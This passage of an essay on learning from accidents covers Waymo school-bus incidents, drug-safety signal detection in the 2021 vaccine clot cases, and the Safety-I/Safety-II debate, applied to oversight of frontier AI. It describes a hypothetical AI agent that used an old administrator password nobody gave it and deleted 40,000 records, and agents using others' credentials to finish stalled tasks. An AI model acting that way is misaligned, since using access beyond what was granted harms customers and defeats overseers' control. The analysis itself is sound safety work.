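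Companies also differ in how much they learn about their vehicles' crashes. A firm that owns its fleet and receives data from every car will hear about minor scrapes, whereas a carmaker may depend on customers to report them. NHTSA found that some companies had described driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and was working with them on corrections.

The reports can also include duplicates, because the order applies to both manufacturers and operators, and two companies can report the same crash. One company may file several versions of a report, in which case NHTSA uses the latest. NHTSA used to present crashes by the system a car was equipped with and now presents them by the system engaged before the crash, so a rise or fall in the counts across that change may come from the new method.

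Mandatory counts can change the behaviour they measure. California required test companies to report each year how often their automated systems disengaged. Koopman and Osyk argued in a 2019 paper, which the NTSB cites, that a company could improve its figure by letting the software stay in control for longer in risky situations.

A single report under the order can still be valuable. On January 23, 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists the crash report as the prompt. The agency didn't need a trend or a mileage figure to open the investigation. But the order covers only crashes, and Waymo's cars had driven dangerously the previous autumn without hitting anyone.

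### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Texas law, like Georgia's, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had programmed its cars to do so, and also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and deployed it broadly in mid-September. With this software, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past it.

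This explanation comes from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo identified the event through field monitoring, and police issued no citation. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such incidents. On October 30 the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it updated every affected car between November 5 and 17.

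NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta on September 22, close to children who were getting off. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), records only that incident. But the agency knew that Waymo's cars covered about 2 million miles a week, and it correctly reasoned that similar incidents had probably already happened. Regulators used the mileage to interpret one event before they had others to count.

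It isn't clear whether Waymo or NHTSA understood the problem first. Waymo's filing dates the engineers' discovery only to October, and NHTSA had been in contact with the company about Atlanta before it opened its investigation. However, Waymo had the data that showed the rate rising, while NHTSA had a single event. The public learned of the problem because somebody filmed it.

A third set of records came from school districts. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin district documented 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, and that Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo's filing lists 12 citations linked to the fault between September 25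 and November 14. The totals differ partly because the cameras record every passing, including those for which nobody issues a citation.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, after comparing the problem with how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software. Nobody had been hurt. Up to that point, counting had worked very well, with a cause and a fix found within two months of the first known event.

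### What happened after the fix

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. By early January the Austin school district knew of 20 cases that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation later that month and published its first findings on March 3 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

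According to the report, a Waymo car with nobody in it approached a school bus from the opposite direction on the morning of January 12 and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it.

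The recall had addressed a fault in how the software decided whether to move. On January 12 the car stopped, then moved off after a human assistant gave it wrong information. A school district's tally would count this as another illegal passing, with nothing to distinguish it from those in the autumn. Investigators needed 50 days and one well-documented case to show that at least some of the danger had a cause other than that fault. Their findings are preliminary, and they have not yet explained why the assistant made the error.

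On March 25 another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to local radio station Talk1370. On November 6, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. It described them as "a large number" without giving a total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

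Neither statement shows whether the fix helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA's count ran to the end of the school year, the period afterwards covered roughly 24 school weeks. Even if the fix halved the weekly rate, there would then be 12 incidents after it for every nine before, so most would still come after the fix. Waymo's figure has a different weakness, because citations depend on police and school officials, and schools close for the summer. A proper comparison would need the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus in each period, which the company could presumably work out from its logs.

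The same figure would help test Waymo's claim that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, made the claim in January. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were ordinary passenger cars, which makes the claim plausible but gives little information about rates.

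In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would be between early 2027 and early 2028. Waymo will have released new driving software many times by then. Findings about the remote assistants may stay useful for longer, since Waymo can replace the software and still depend on a person to respond when a car requests help.

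## Blood clots after COVID-19 vaccines in 2021

Outsiders can't calculate a rate for Waymo's school bus violations because they don't know how often its cars meet a stopped bus. Drug regulators have long had a similar problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but many side effects go unreported, and the regulators often don't know how many people took the drug. They use a statistical method that needs neither figure, and it is probably the best argument for counting from any industry.

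### How regulators search reports for side effects

The method is called disproportionality analysis. Analysts check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. They sort every report in the database into four cells:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

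The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Suppose a database holds 100 reports about a new painkiller, 6 of them describing liver damage, and 10,000 reports about all other drugs, 60 of them describing liver damage. The shares are 0.06 and 0.006, so the PRR is 10.

Evans, Waller and Davis developed the ratio on the Yellow Card database of British reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). They treated a result as a signal, meaning a possible hazard to investigate, if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four cells are from the values expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. If the painkiller and liver damage were unrelated, fewer than one of the painkiller's 100 reports would be expected to mention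 liver damage. Six do, which gives a chi-squared value of about 44.

Just under 5% of unrelated pairs reach a value of 4 or more by chance, so testing thousands of pairs produces many false alarms. The other two conditions remove some of these. Analysts still use the rule, sometimes also correcting for the number of pairs tested, as in *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which covers Japanese reports on antibiotics.

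The method works well even when reports are missing. If doctors report only a tenth of the painkiller's side effects, a and b shrink together and the share stays at 6%, as long as doctors underreport liver damage and other problems equally. The method can also expose dangers that no single doctor would suspect. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack while taking a painkiller has little reason to blame the painkiller, because heart attacks are common. Only somebody who sees reports from thousands of doctors can tell that there are too many heart attacks. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), these methods have detected many adverse reactions before other methods did, though not reactions of every type.

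Evans and colleagues applied their rule retrospectively to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports, and it produced 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew, which suggests that the method finds real ones. Another 13% probably came from the illness being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation, which a small team could plausibly do.

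All this depends on a large body of other reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates medicines in the European Union, recommends the statistics for databases too big for people to read every report. It also assumes that the comparison reports cover many different products, most of which don't cause the event. Everyone has to use the same names for events, so drug regulators share a medical dictionary, MedDRA.

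Even then, a large number of reports about minor problems can hide a serious one. If patients send in 900 more reports of nausea from the painkiller, the six cases of liver damage become 0.6% of its reports and the PRR falls to 1, although the drug is as dangerous as before.

### Clots with too few platelets

In March 2021, European regulators were reviewing an illness in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The patients had blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and very few platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The combination was strange because people with few platelets usually bleed.

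By March 16, about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. EMA had 469 reports of blood clots of all kinds, fewer than it would expect in the general population, according to *Benefits of COVID-19 vaccine AstraZeneca still outweigh the risks*, a notice from the Belgian medicines regulator, AFMPS. That total was reassuring, but EMA had also reviewed 18 cases of clots in the brain's veins and seven of clots in multiple blood vessels, and it thought these might be linked to the vaccine.

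The total was misleading because doctors don't report every clot, and comparing reported clots with all the clots that normally occur will make almost any vaccine look safe. *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination* avoids this by following a defined group, 281,264 people in Denmark and Norway who had received a first dose. It found 59 clots in veins where the general population's rates predicted 30. Clots in the brain's veins were about 20 times as common as expected, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 42. The excess of these brain clots was 2.5 per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about seven people in the whole group.

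Doctors had recognised the illness before anyone had such precise figures. By March 20, Norway had given 132,686 people a first dose and had stopped using the vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *Studies suggest link between blood clots, AstraZeneca COVID vaccine*. Five of those vaccinated, all health workers aged 32 to 54, had fallen ill seven to ten days after their dose, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that three died. In *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination*, Schultz, Sørvoll and colleagues (2021) used the number vaccinated to help argue that the vaccine was responsible. Five such cases among 50 million vaccinated people would have been much weaker evidence.

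EMA then examined the cases in its database in depth. By March 22 it had 62 reports of clots in the brain's veins and 24 of clots in the abdomen, and 18 of these patients had died, according to the notice republished by the Cyprus Press and Information Office (2021). In early April, EMA's safety committee concluded that there was probably a causal link between the vaccine and the clots. Brain cases had risen from 18 to 62 within a week, probably in part because doctors had read the news and looked again at their own patients. The EMA guideline lists publicity as one reason reports can increase without any change in a medicine's safety.

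### What the blood samples added

Counting cases could not show how a vaccine might cause clots and destroy platelets at the same time. On April 9, Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues published *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (2021), a study of 11 patients in Germany and Austria. Nine were women, the median age was 36, and six had died.

The illness looked like a known reaction to heparin, a drug used to treat clots. In that reaction, the immune system makes antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The antibodies activate the platelets, which form clots and get used up. None of the 11 patients had received heparin before they fell ill. The team also tested blood that hospitals had sent in from other people with suspected vaccine reactions. All 28 samples that screened positive for the antibodies also activated platelets in the laboratory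 without any heparin.

The same experiments suggested a treatment, because immune globulin, a preparation of antibodies from donated blood, stopped the platelets from activating. Schultz and colleagues published the five Norwegian cases on the same day, reporting high levels of the same antibodies in every patient. A week later, Scully, Singh and colleagues (2021) described 23 patients in Britain in *Pathologic Antibodies to Platelet Factor 4 after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination*.

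Doctors could now test for the illness and treat it much as they treated the heparin reaction. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* explained to British clinicians that they could give immune globulin and an anticoagulant other than heparin without waiting for laboratory results. The evidence on treatment was weaker than the evidence on the cause. The service's commentary on the British study mentions that some patients had improved on heparin. The advice to avoid heparin rested mainly on the illness's resemblance to the heparin reaction, since nobody had compared groups of patients who did and did not receive the drug.

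### Six cases in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine on February 27, 2021. Like AstraZeneca's, it used a modified common virus (an adenovirus) to carry genetic instructions into cells. Vaccination began on March 2. Between March 19 and April 12, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and the public, received six reports of recipients who had both clots in the brain's veins and low platelet counts.

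On April 13 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause. More than 6.8 million doses had been given by then (CDC and FDA, 2021). All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who had fallen ill six to 13 days after vaccination, and one had died. The pause was meant partly to tell doctors about the illness and warn them that treating it with heparin, which four of the six women had received, might be dangerous.

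In *Johnson & Johnson/Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine and Cerebral Venous Sinus Thrombosis with Thrombocytopenia* (2021), a presentation to clinicians two days later, the CDC calculated how many clots in the brain's veins would have occurred by chance. Such clots normally affect 0.5 to 2 people per 100,000 a year. The CDC multiplied this rate by the number of doses and by the average time since vaccination, about 20 days. The table gives its result for women aged 20 to 50, along with results from the same method for everyone who received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and for the two mRNA vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna.

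| Group | Doses | Clots in the brain's veins expected by chance | Reported by April 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 20–50, Johnson & Johnson | 1.4 million | 0.4–1.6 | 6 |
| Everyone, Johnson & Johnson | 6.86 million | 1.9–7.7 | 6 |
| Everyone, mRNA vaccines | 182.6 million | 51–205 | 3 |

The first row is the CDC's evidence that there were 4 to 15 times as many cases as expected by chance. This is slightly overstated, because the youngest patient was 18, so at most five of the six belong in that age group, and because the CDC chose the group after seeing who had fallen ill. Six clots among all recipients would not have been unusual at the higher background rates.

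The bottom row shows how incomplete voluntary reports are. At least 50 people should have had such a clot by coincidence after an mRNA vaccine, but VAERS had reports of only three. Ordinary clots after vaccination are seldom reported, so the six Johnson & Johnson cases may well have been reported because they were so unusual, or because doctors had read about the European ones.

The comparison is far more persuasive when limited to clots with low platelets. There were six after 6.86 million Johnson & Johnson doses and none after 182.6 million mRNA doses. If every dose had carried the same risk, the chance of all six following the Johnson & Johnson vaccine would be about one in 440 million. Differences in who got which vaccine, and in how alert their doctors were, weaken this calculation but can't plausibly explain such a low probability. Six cases were enough because the CDC knew how many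 doses people had received and had two other vaccines for comparison. Laboratory evidence also supported this conclusion, as five of the six women had taken the antibody test and all five were positive.

The CDC's more systematic surveillance, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, monitors a defined group of patients through their medical records. It had found no cases among about 113,000 Johnson & Johnson doses. At the reported rate of 0.87 cases per million doses, one case would be expected in roughly 1.1 million doses. The Datalink covered too few doses to be likely to give this warning, which came from patchy reports across the whole country.

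The CDC did not base its argument on a PRR either. The ratio was undefined, because nobody had reported the combination after the mRNA vaccines and the formula would have divided by zero. Even with a larger set of comparison products, analysts would have needed a name to search for. In *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) call thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) "a newly defined condition". They reviewed 13,725 reports on the vaccine, 97% of them nonserious and many about headaches, fever or chills. Only 17 were of TTS, or about one report in 800.

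Analysts later searched for the clots alone, with ambiguous results. In *Association of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis with mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines*, Park, Park and colleagues (2022) ran a disproportionality analysis on the World Health Organization's database and found a significant signal for the mRNA vaccines as well, based on 756 cases among more than 1.1 million reports. Some of these cases may have been real reactions, but after the publicity of 2021 doctors also had a reason to report ordinary clots that they would not have reported before.

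### What the rate was for

To decide whether to resume vaccination, officials needed to know how common the reaction was and in whom. Close study of the patients could not provide this information. By April 21, VAERS had 15 confirmed cases from 7.98 million doses. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, calculated 7.0 cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 in older women.

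They estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19 in a month, and cause seven cases of TTS. In women of 50 and over, a million doses would prevent 394 deaths and cause about one case. On April 23 the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. The four members who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

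A drawback of the alarm was that fewer people were willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The share fell from 49% before the pause to 19% on April 19, in a survey that MacNeil and colleagues cite. Other surveys gave conflicting results on whether people had become less willing to be vaccinated in general.

The six cases were also only part of the harm already under way. About half of all doses had been given in the two weeks before the pause, so many recipients had not yet had time to develop symptoms. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* reports 54 cases among people vaccinated by August 31, 39 of them in people vaccinated before April 13.

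The one earlier case was a 25-year-old man in the vaccine's main clinical trial, who developed a clot in the brain's veins with low platelets and tested positive for the antibodies. Nobody had yet described the syndrome when the FDA authorised the vaccine, and a single clot in a large trial is hard to distinguish from chance. With the German and Austrian findings, investigators could have recognised the case at once.

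According to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management*, the agency keeps a list of designated medical events, which are conditions that are serious in themselves and often caused by medicines. It pays special attention to reports of these events even when there are too few to produce a statistical signal.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier AI does produce unusual cases. A model that files visa applications on a live government website is as conspicuous as a patient with clots and low platelets, and a regulator could list the events that deserve review after a single report. Speed is not a serious obstacle for widely used models, because US officials paused the vaccine six weeks after the first dose and a leading model normally stays in service for months. A model still being tested, however, may not run often enough to give a meaningful incident rate.

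AI developers also have exposure figures, which are better than dose counts because a developer's servers can log every run. But the US government published the number of vaccine doses, while AI developers keep most of their usage data private. A developer that searches its logs for incidents can therefore calculate a rate like the one the CDC used, but an outsider usually can't.

Frontier AI most clearly lacks a basis for comparison. Drug databases contain thousands of products, and most of them don't cause any given reaction. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they use similar methods. If 6% of the reports about every leading model described an agent that deleted data, each model's PRR would be 1 and analysts would find nothing unusual. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the unvaccinated population, whose normal rate of clots gave the CDC its baseline. A developer could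 compare a new model with its predecessor on the same tasks, but would miss any fault that both share.

AI also has no equivalent of MedDRA, and its public incident databases do not even agree on what counts as an incident.

Greinacher and colleagues could test a patient's blood, but they could not vaccinate the same person again without the antibodies to see what happened. An AI developer can do this kind of experiment by running the same model a thousand times from the same starting point and changing one thing at a time. However, hospitals in Germany, Austria, Norway and Britain had their own patients and samples and did not have to ask AstraZeneca for them. Researchers outside an AI company can experiment on a model once it is on sale, but they usually depend on the company for the transcript of the run that went wrong.

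## What safety science says about learning from accidents

Crash investigators, vaccine regulators and compilers of incident databases all start from something that went wrong. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks they should pay more attention to ordinary work. If he is right, a regulator who chooses between in-depth investigations and trend statistics on incidents will neglect ordinary work either way.

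### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), describes an activity that fails once in 10,000 attempts. Regulators demand a report on the failure, specialists look for its causes, and somebody enters it in a database. Hardly anyone studies the 9,999 attempts that succeeded. The paper calls this approach Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. It proposes adding Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right and involves studying how everyday work succeeds.

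The 1 in 10,000 ratio is only an illustration. Things go wrong for up to about 10% of hospital patients, depending on how people count. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, which applies the same argument to air traffic control, puts the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight at 1.4 in 10 million.

The more important claim is that successes and failures arise in the same way. An emergency doctor who followed every page of a 50-page asthma guideline would have almost no time left to treat the patient, so staff adjust what they do to the time, equipment and information they have. These adjustments usually succeed, but occasionally several combine badly. Hollnagel and colleagues distinguish *work as imagined* (what procedures and managers describe) from *work as done*. When an investigator finds that a nurse skipped a step before an accident, nurses may be skipping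 that step every week without harm.

One criticism of in-depth investigation is that investigators often infer causes they cannot observe, because some of the conditions behind an accident may have existed only briefly, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel that day between two departments. Hollnagel and colleagues prefer to choose events by frequency rather than severity, and recommend studying many ordinary events in breadth instead of single severe events in depth.

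They also criticize counts of failures. If safety means the absence of accidents, a perfectly safe hospital has nothing to measure, and its managers cannot show that their spending on safety achieved anything.

Statisticians can partly answer Hollnagel, because a failure rate already includes the 9,999 successes. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an activity fails once in 10,000 attempts or once in 1,000. One failure is ten times as likely under the higher rate. One success is almost equally likely under either, but 9,999 successes in a row are about 8,100 times as likely under the lower rate, so together they are strong evidence of how often the activity fails. But a rate only counts the successes, and Hollnagel wants to know how people achieved them.

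### A Safety-II inquiry at an AI developer

After the wholesaler's agent found an old administrator password and deleted 40,000 records, a Safety-II inquiry would look at the thousands of other runs in which an agent ran into a locked table or a broken tool and still finished the job. Some agents will have asked the user for permission, while others may have used someone else's password and deleted exactly the right records. Nobody complained about those runs, so no incident database contains them.

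The inquiry would also cover the developer's staff. A published safety framework describes "work as imagined", in which evaluators test a model and senior managers review the results before release. An observer who spent two weeks with the evaluators might find them repairing faulty test environments by hand to meet a release date. The observer might also find that a reviewer who gets 300 alerts a day opens only the 40 that look worst, and would then ask how the reviewer picks them and whether the choice changes when a release is close.

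Safety-II, as Hollnagel and colleagues describe it, treats people's adjustments as a resource, and this part of it fits AI badly. Doctors and nurses usually understand what a rule is for, but there is less reason to trust the improvisations of an agent whose training rewarded it for finishing stalled tasks. If the agent gets the right result with a password that nobody gave it, the run is an incident even though the customer sees a success.

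### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, edited a 2006 book with Hollnagel and David Woods on resilience engineering, the field behind Safety-II, but has since become one of Hollnagel's harshest critics. She has worked in safety engineering for 40 years and helped write the reports on the Columbia, Deepwater Horizon and Texas City accidents. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man, because engineers have always tried to anticipate hazards rather than wait for accidents. In her own approach, engineers identify the dangerous states a system could enter, work backwards from each one to the scenarios that could lead there, and then design the whole system, including its managers and regulators, to prevent them.

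She also thinks people learn the wrong lessons from success. Her husband always fills the car's tank before he comes home, so she never checks the gauge. One day he doesn't fill it and she is stranded, because the trips that went well had taught her that she didn't need to look.

NASA drew a similar lesson from the foam strikes that its shuttles survived. But Hollnagel could fairly answer that Leveson's example supports him. If somebody had asked why the tank was always full while it still was, they would have found that it depended on one person's habit. The successful trips misled her because she noticed only their outcome.

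Leveson also objects that "going right" is too vague a goal. In *Safety-III* (2026), she imagines a chemical plant that meets its daily production quota while it pollutes the surrounding area. More can go right at the plant without any reduction in what goes wrong. Similarly, a developer could report that its AI agents complete more tasks than ever even as the number of incidents grows.

Hollnagel has argued that one good description of daily work can replace hundreds of thousands of incident reports. Leveson replies that serious accidents happen when something unexpected occurs, which a description of normal work leaves out. She credits NASA's reporting system with revealing patterns of pilot error that engineers traced to cockpit design and corrected before anyone crashed.

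Leveson is less convincing on accident investigation. She sees no reason for an investigator to spend time on how things usually go right, because the engineers already know. They designed the brakes to stop the car, so the investigator only has to find out why the brakes didn't. This reasoning works for brakes, but less well for people, as her own examples of puzzling pilot behaviour suggest, and even less well for AI models. Developers train a model and have no blueprint that explains its behaviour, so they often don't know why it usually respects a locked table. Without that knowledge, it is hard to say what was different in an incident where it didn't.

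Leveson and resilience engineers disagree mainly about design. According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *Safe by design* (2020), Leveson thinks that if safety depends on people adapting, the designers have not controlled the hazards properly. Resilience engineers answer that every design is incomplete and somebody has to fill the gaps. The post also points out that investigators tend to notice people's adaptations only when these contributed to an incident. This biases accident reports, and reading more of them can't correct it.

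In practice the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, and they accept that most adverse events are simple enough for the usual methods. Leveson finds this exasperating because Hollnagel reaches the same conclusion in his book after some 200 pages of attacking those methods.

### Does Safety-II make anything safer?

The best evidence comes from hospitals, and it is limited. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) screened 5,298 records and found 22 articles on 16 practical tools. Five of the 22 contained no empirical evaluation. Most of the others assessed whether a tool gave staff insight into everyday work or improved their well-being, and few measured patient outcomes.

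The most common tool is Learning from Excellence, in which staff report good work by colleagues and a small team reviews the reports and passes on the lessons. In one British children's intensive care unit, 93% of the staff surveyed thought it could improve morale and 87% thought it could improve care. Staff in a French unit were similarly positive, but none of the measured changes was statistically significant.

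Two studies in the review report more objective outcomes. A British children's unit gave positive feedback to staff who prescribed antibiotics well, and its use of antibiotics fell by 6.5%. A British unit for acutely ill adults studied its successful rescues each month and reported a large drop in cardiac arrests. The review's table gives that drop as from 4.3 per 100 to 1.1 per 1,000 and also as "more than 50%". Those rates would be a 97% reduction, so one of the denominators is probably a misprint. Most of the studies in the review were descriptive, so it is hard to know how much would have improved anyway.

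Safety-I, which tries to reduce harm by learning from errors, does not have a strong record in hospitals. In *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018) say that few evaluations show convincing reductions in harm despite major investment, and consider whether that is a reason to abandon the approach. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues that it isn't, because hospitals often apply Safety-I badly.

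Lawton's early research suggests how the approaches can work together. In the late 1980s, one in 1,000 of Britain's railway shunters, who couple and uncouple trains, died at work each year. She set out to learn why they broke the rules meant to protect them. The death rate showed that the job was exceptionally dangerous, but finding out why the rules didn't help required studying how shunters really worked.

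### Three complaints about single investigations

The first complaint about investigating single accidents in depth is hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't been told. An investigator who reads a transcript after an AI agent has destroyed a database also knows the outcome, so the line in which the agent mentions a password looks like an obvious warning, though the same line may appear in hundreds of harmless runs.

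Leveson recommends the usual remedy, asking why an action made sense to the person at the time. Comparing the accident with ordinary work, in the spirit of Safety-II, also helps. For instance, the NTSB found that about half of the helicopter flights on one stretch of the route near Washington had exceeded the altitude ceiling, so the accident crew's altitude was not unusual.

Investigators can also stop at a convenient cause, often the last person who operated the equipment. Hollnagel and colleagues remark that people trace an accident backwards until they reach the root cause or run out of time and money. Leveson agrees, and her version of safety engineering has no root causes. She asks why the whole set of controls, from the operator to the regulator, failed to prevent the loss. An AI developer could also stop at "the model misbehaved" and retrain the model, leaving the old password in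 the customer's files.

The third complaint is that investigators prepare everyone for the last accident. The Space Review describes a case in which even this preparation did not prevent a repeat. After a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, special teams inspected the wiring of existing boosters, engineers tested how insulation wears, and launch crews received new tools and procedures. Twelve years later, the same type of simple wiring problem destroyed another rocket.

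Leveson concedes part of this in her 2026 paper, where she calls it extremely inefficient to wait for accidents and remove their causes one at a time. But she values investigation because it exposes false assumptions about how a system works, each of which can contribute to many possible accidents. The army pilots near Washington, for example, had assumed that keeping to the published altitude kept them clear of airliners, and correcting that belief is useful on every helicopter route.

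### Heinrich's triangle

People who count minor events often justify it with a theory from 1931. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the small events at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion. If so, counting small events would give excellent early warning, since a company could observe hundreds of them before anyone died.

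The ratio is not fixed, since the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes differ widely between medication errors, emergency department visits and road accidents. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, one critic objects that Heinrich relied on supervisors' accident reports. Manuele (2017) lists the belief that reducing accidents reduces severe injuries equally as a myth that safety professionals should drop.

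Relying on the triangle does harm when minor and fatal injuries have different causes. According to Safety+Health, Taubitz, who directed global safety at General Motors in the late 1980s, noticed with his colleagues that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. When they told senior managers, he said, belief in the triangle was "a huge barrier". Better gloves, for example, could halve a factory's injuries without making anyone less likely to die under a press.

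Uber's incident log had the same defect before the Tempe crash, since most of its entries recorded other drivers hitting the test cars. Leveson adds that minor incidents and major accidents in complex systems often have unrelated causes, which also counts against Hollnagel's advice to choose which events to study by their frequency.

A weaker version of the theory has held up better. In this version, a rise in minor events at one site is a reason to look closer, but no fixed ratio can predict deaths from it. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health used mine safety records to test whether near misses and lesser injuries at a workplace affect its number of deaths over time. The headline of ISHN's *The safety triangle*, a question-and-answer article about the study, calls the triangle useful yet complicated.

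A small event is most informative when it develops the same way as the accident people fear but stops short of it. Helicopters passing close to airliners near Washington fit this description, but a sprained ankle at General Motors did not. Telling such events apart requires understanding how the accident would happen, and a count alone doesn't provide that understanding.

### Samples of one or fewer

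In 1991, March, Sproull and Tamuz asked how organisations learn when they have very few past events to learn from. An army, for example, may not fight a war for decades. One of their answers is to experience the rare event more richly, by having people with different jobs and interests record many aspects of it and interpret them in several ways.

March and his colleagues also suggest that an organisation can learn from a sample of fewer than one by using events that didn't quite happen. It can let a near miss stand in for an accident, or work out hypothetical histories in which one condition was different. But they saw that a near miss doesn't settle which lesson people should draw. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that the safeguards work.

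A little arithmetic shows when one event studied closely is worth more than several studied briefly. Suppose analysts want to estimate some typical feature of a kind of incident, such as how long a fault goes unnoticed. Let *B* be the variance between incidents, and *E* the variance of the error in any single account of one incident. If analysts average *n* incidents, with *k* independent accounts of each, the variance of their estimate is

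B/n + E/(nk)

If accounts are poor (error variance *E* = 9) and incidents are alike (between-incident variance *B* = 1), two incidents with one account each give a variance of 5, while one incident with nine accounts gives a variance of 2, so it is better to study one incident thoroughly. If the values are swapped, so that accounts are good and incidents differ a lot, the single incident gives about 9.1 and the two incidents still give 5.

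Incidents involving one AI model are probably closer to the first case, because all copies of the model share the same flaws and news stories describe the incidents poorly. Incidents differ more across developers and over several years, so a larger sample becomes worth having. The formula also assumes that accounts are independent, and nine articles that repeat one company's statement count as one account.

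### Scoring how close a near miss came

In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which treats a near miss as a fraction of an accident. The NRC says the proposal came from a review group that reported in September 1978, six months before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

Analysts at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) begin with event reports from nuclear plants. They match the failures that occurred to the accident sequences in a risk model of the plant, which maps the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core. Then they estimate the probability that the core's remaining protections would also fail, called the conditional core damage probability. If a safety component was out of order for a while and nothing else happened, they instead calculate how much that raised the probability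 of core damage over the period. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

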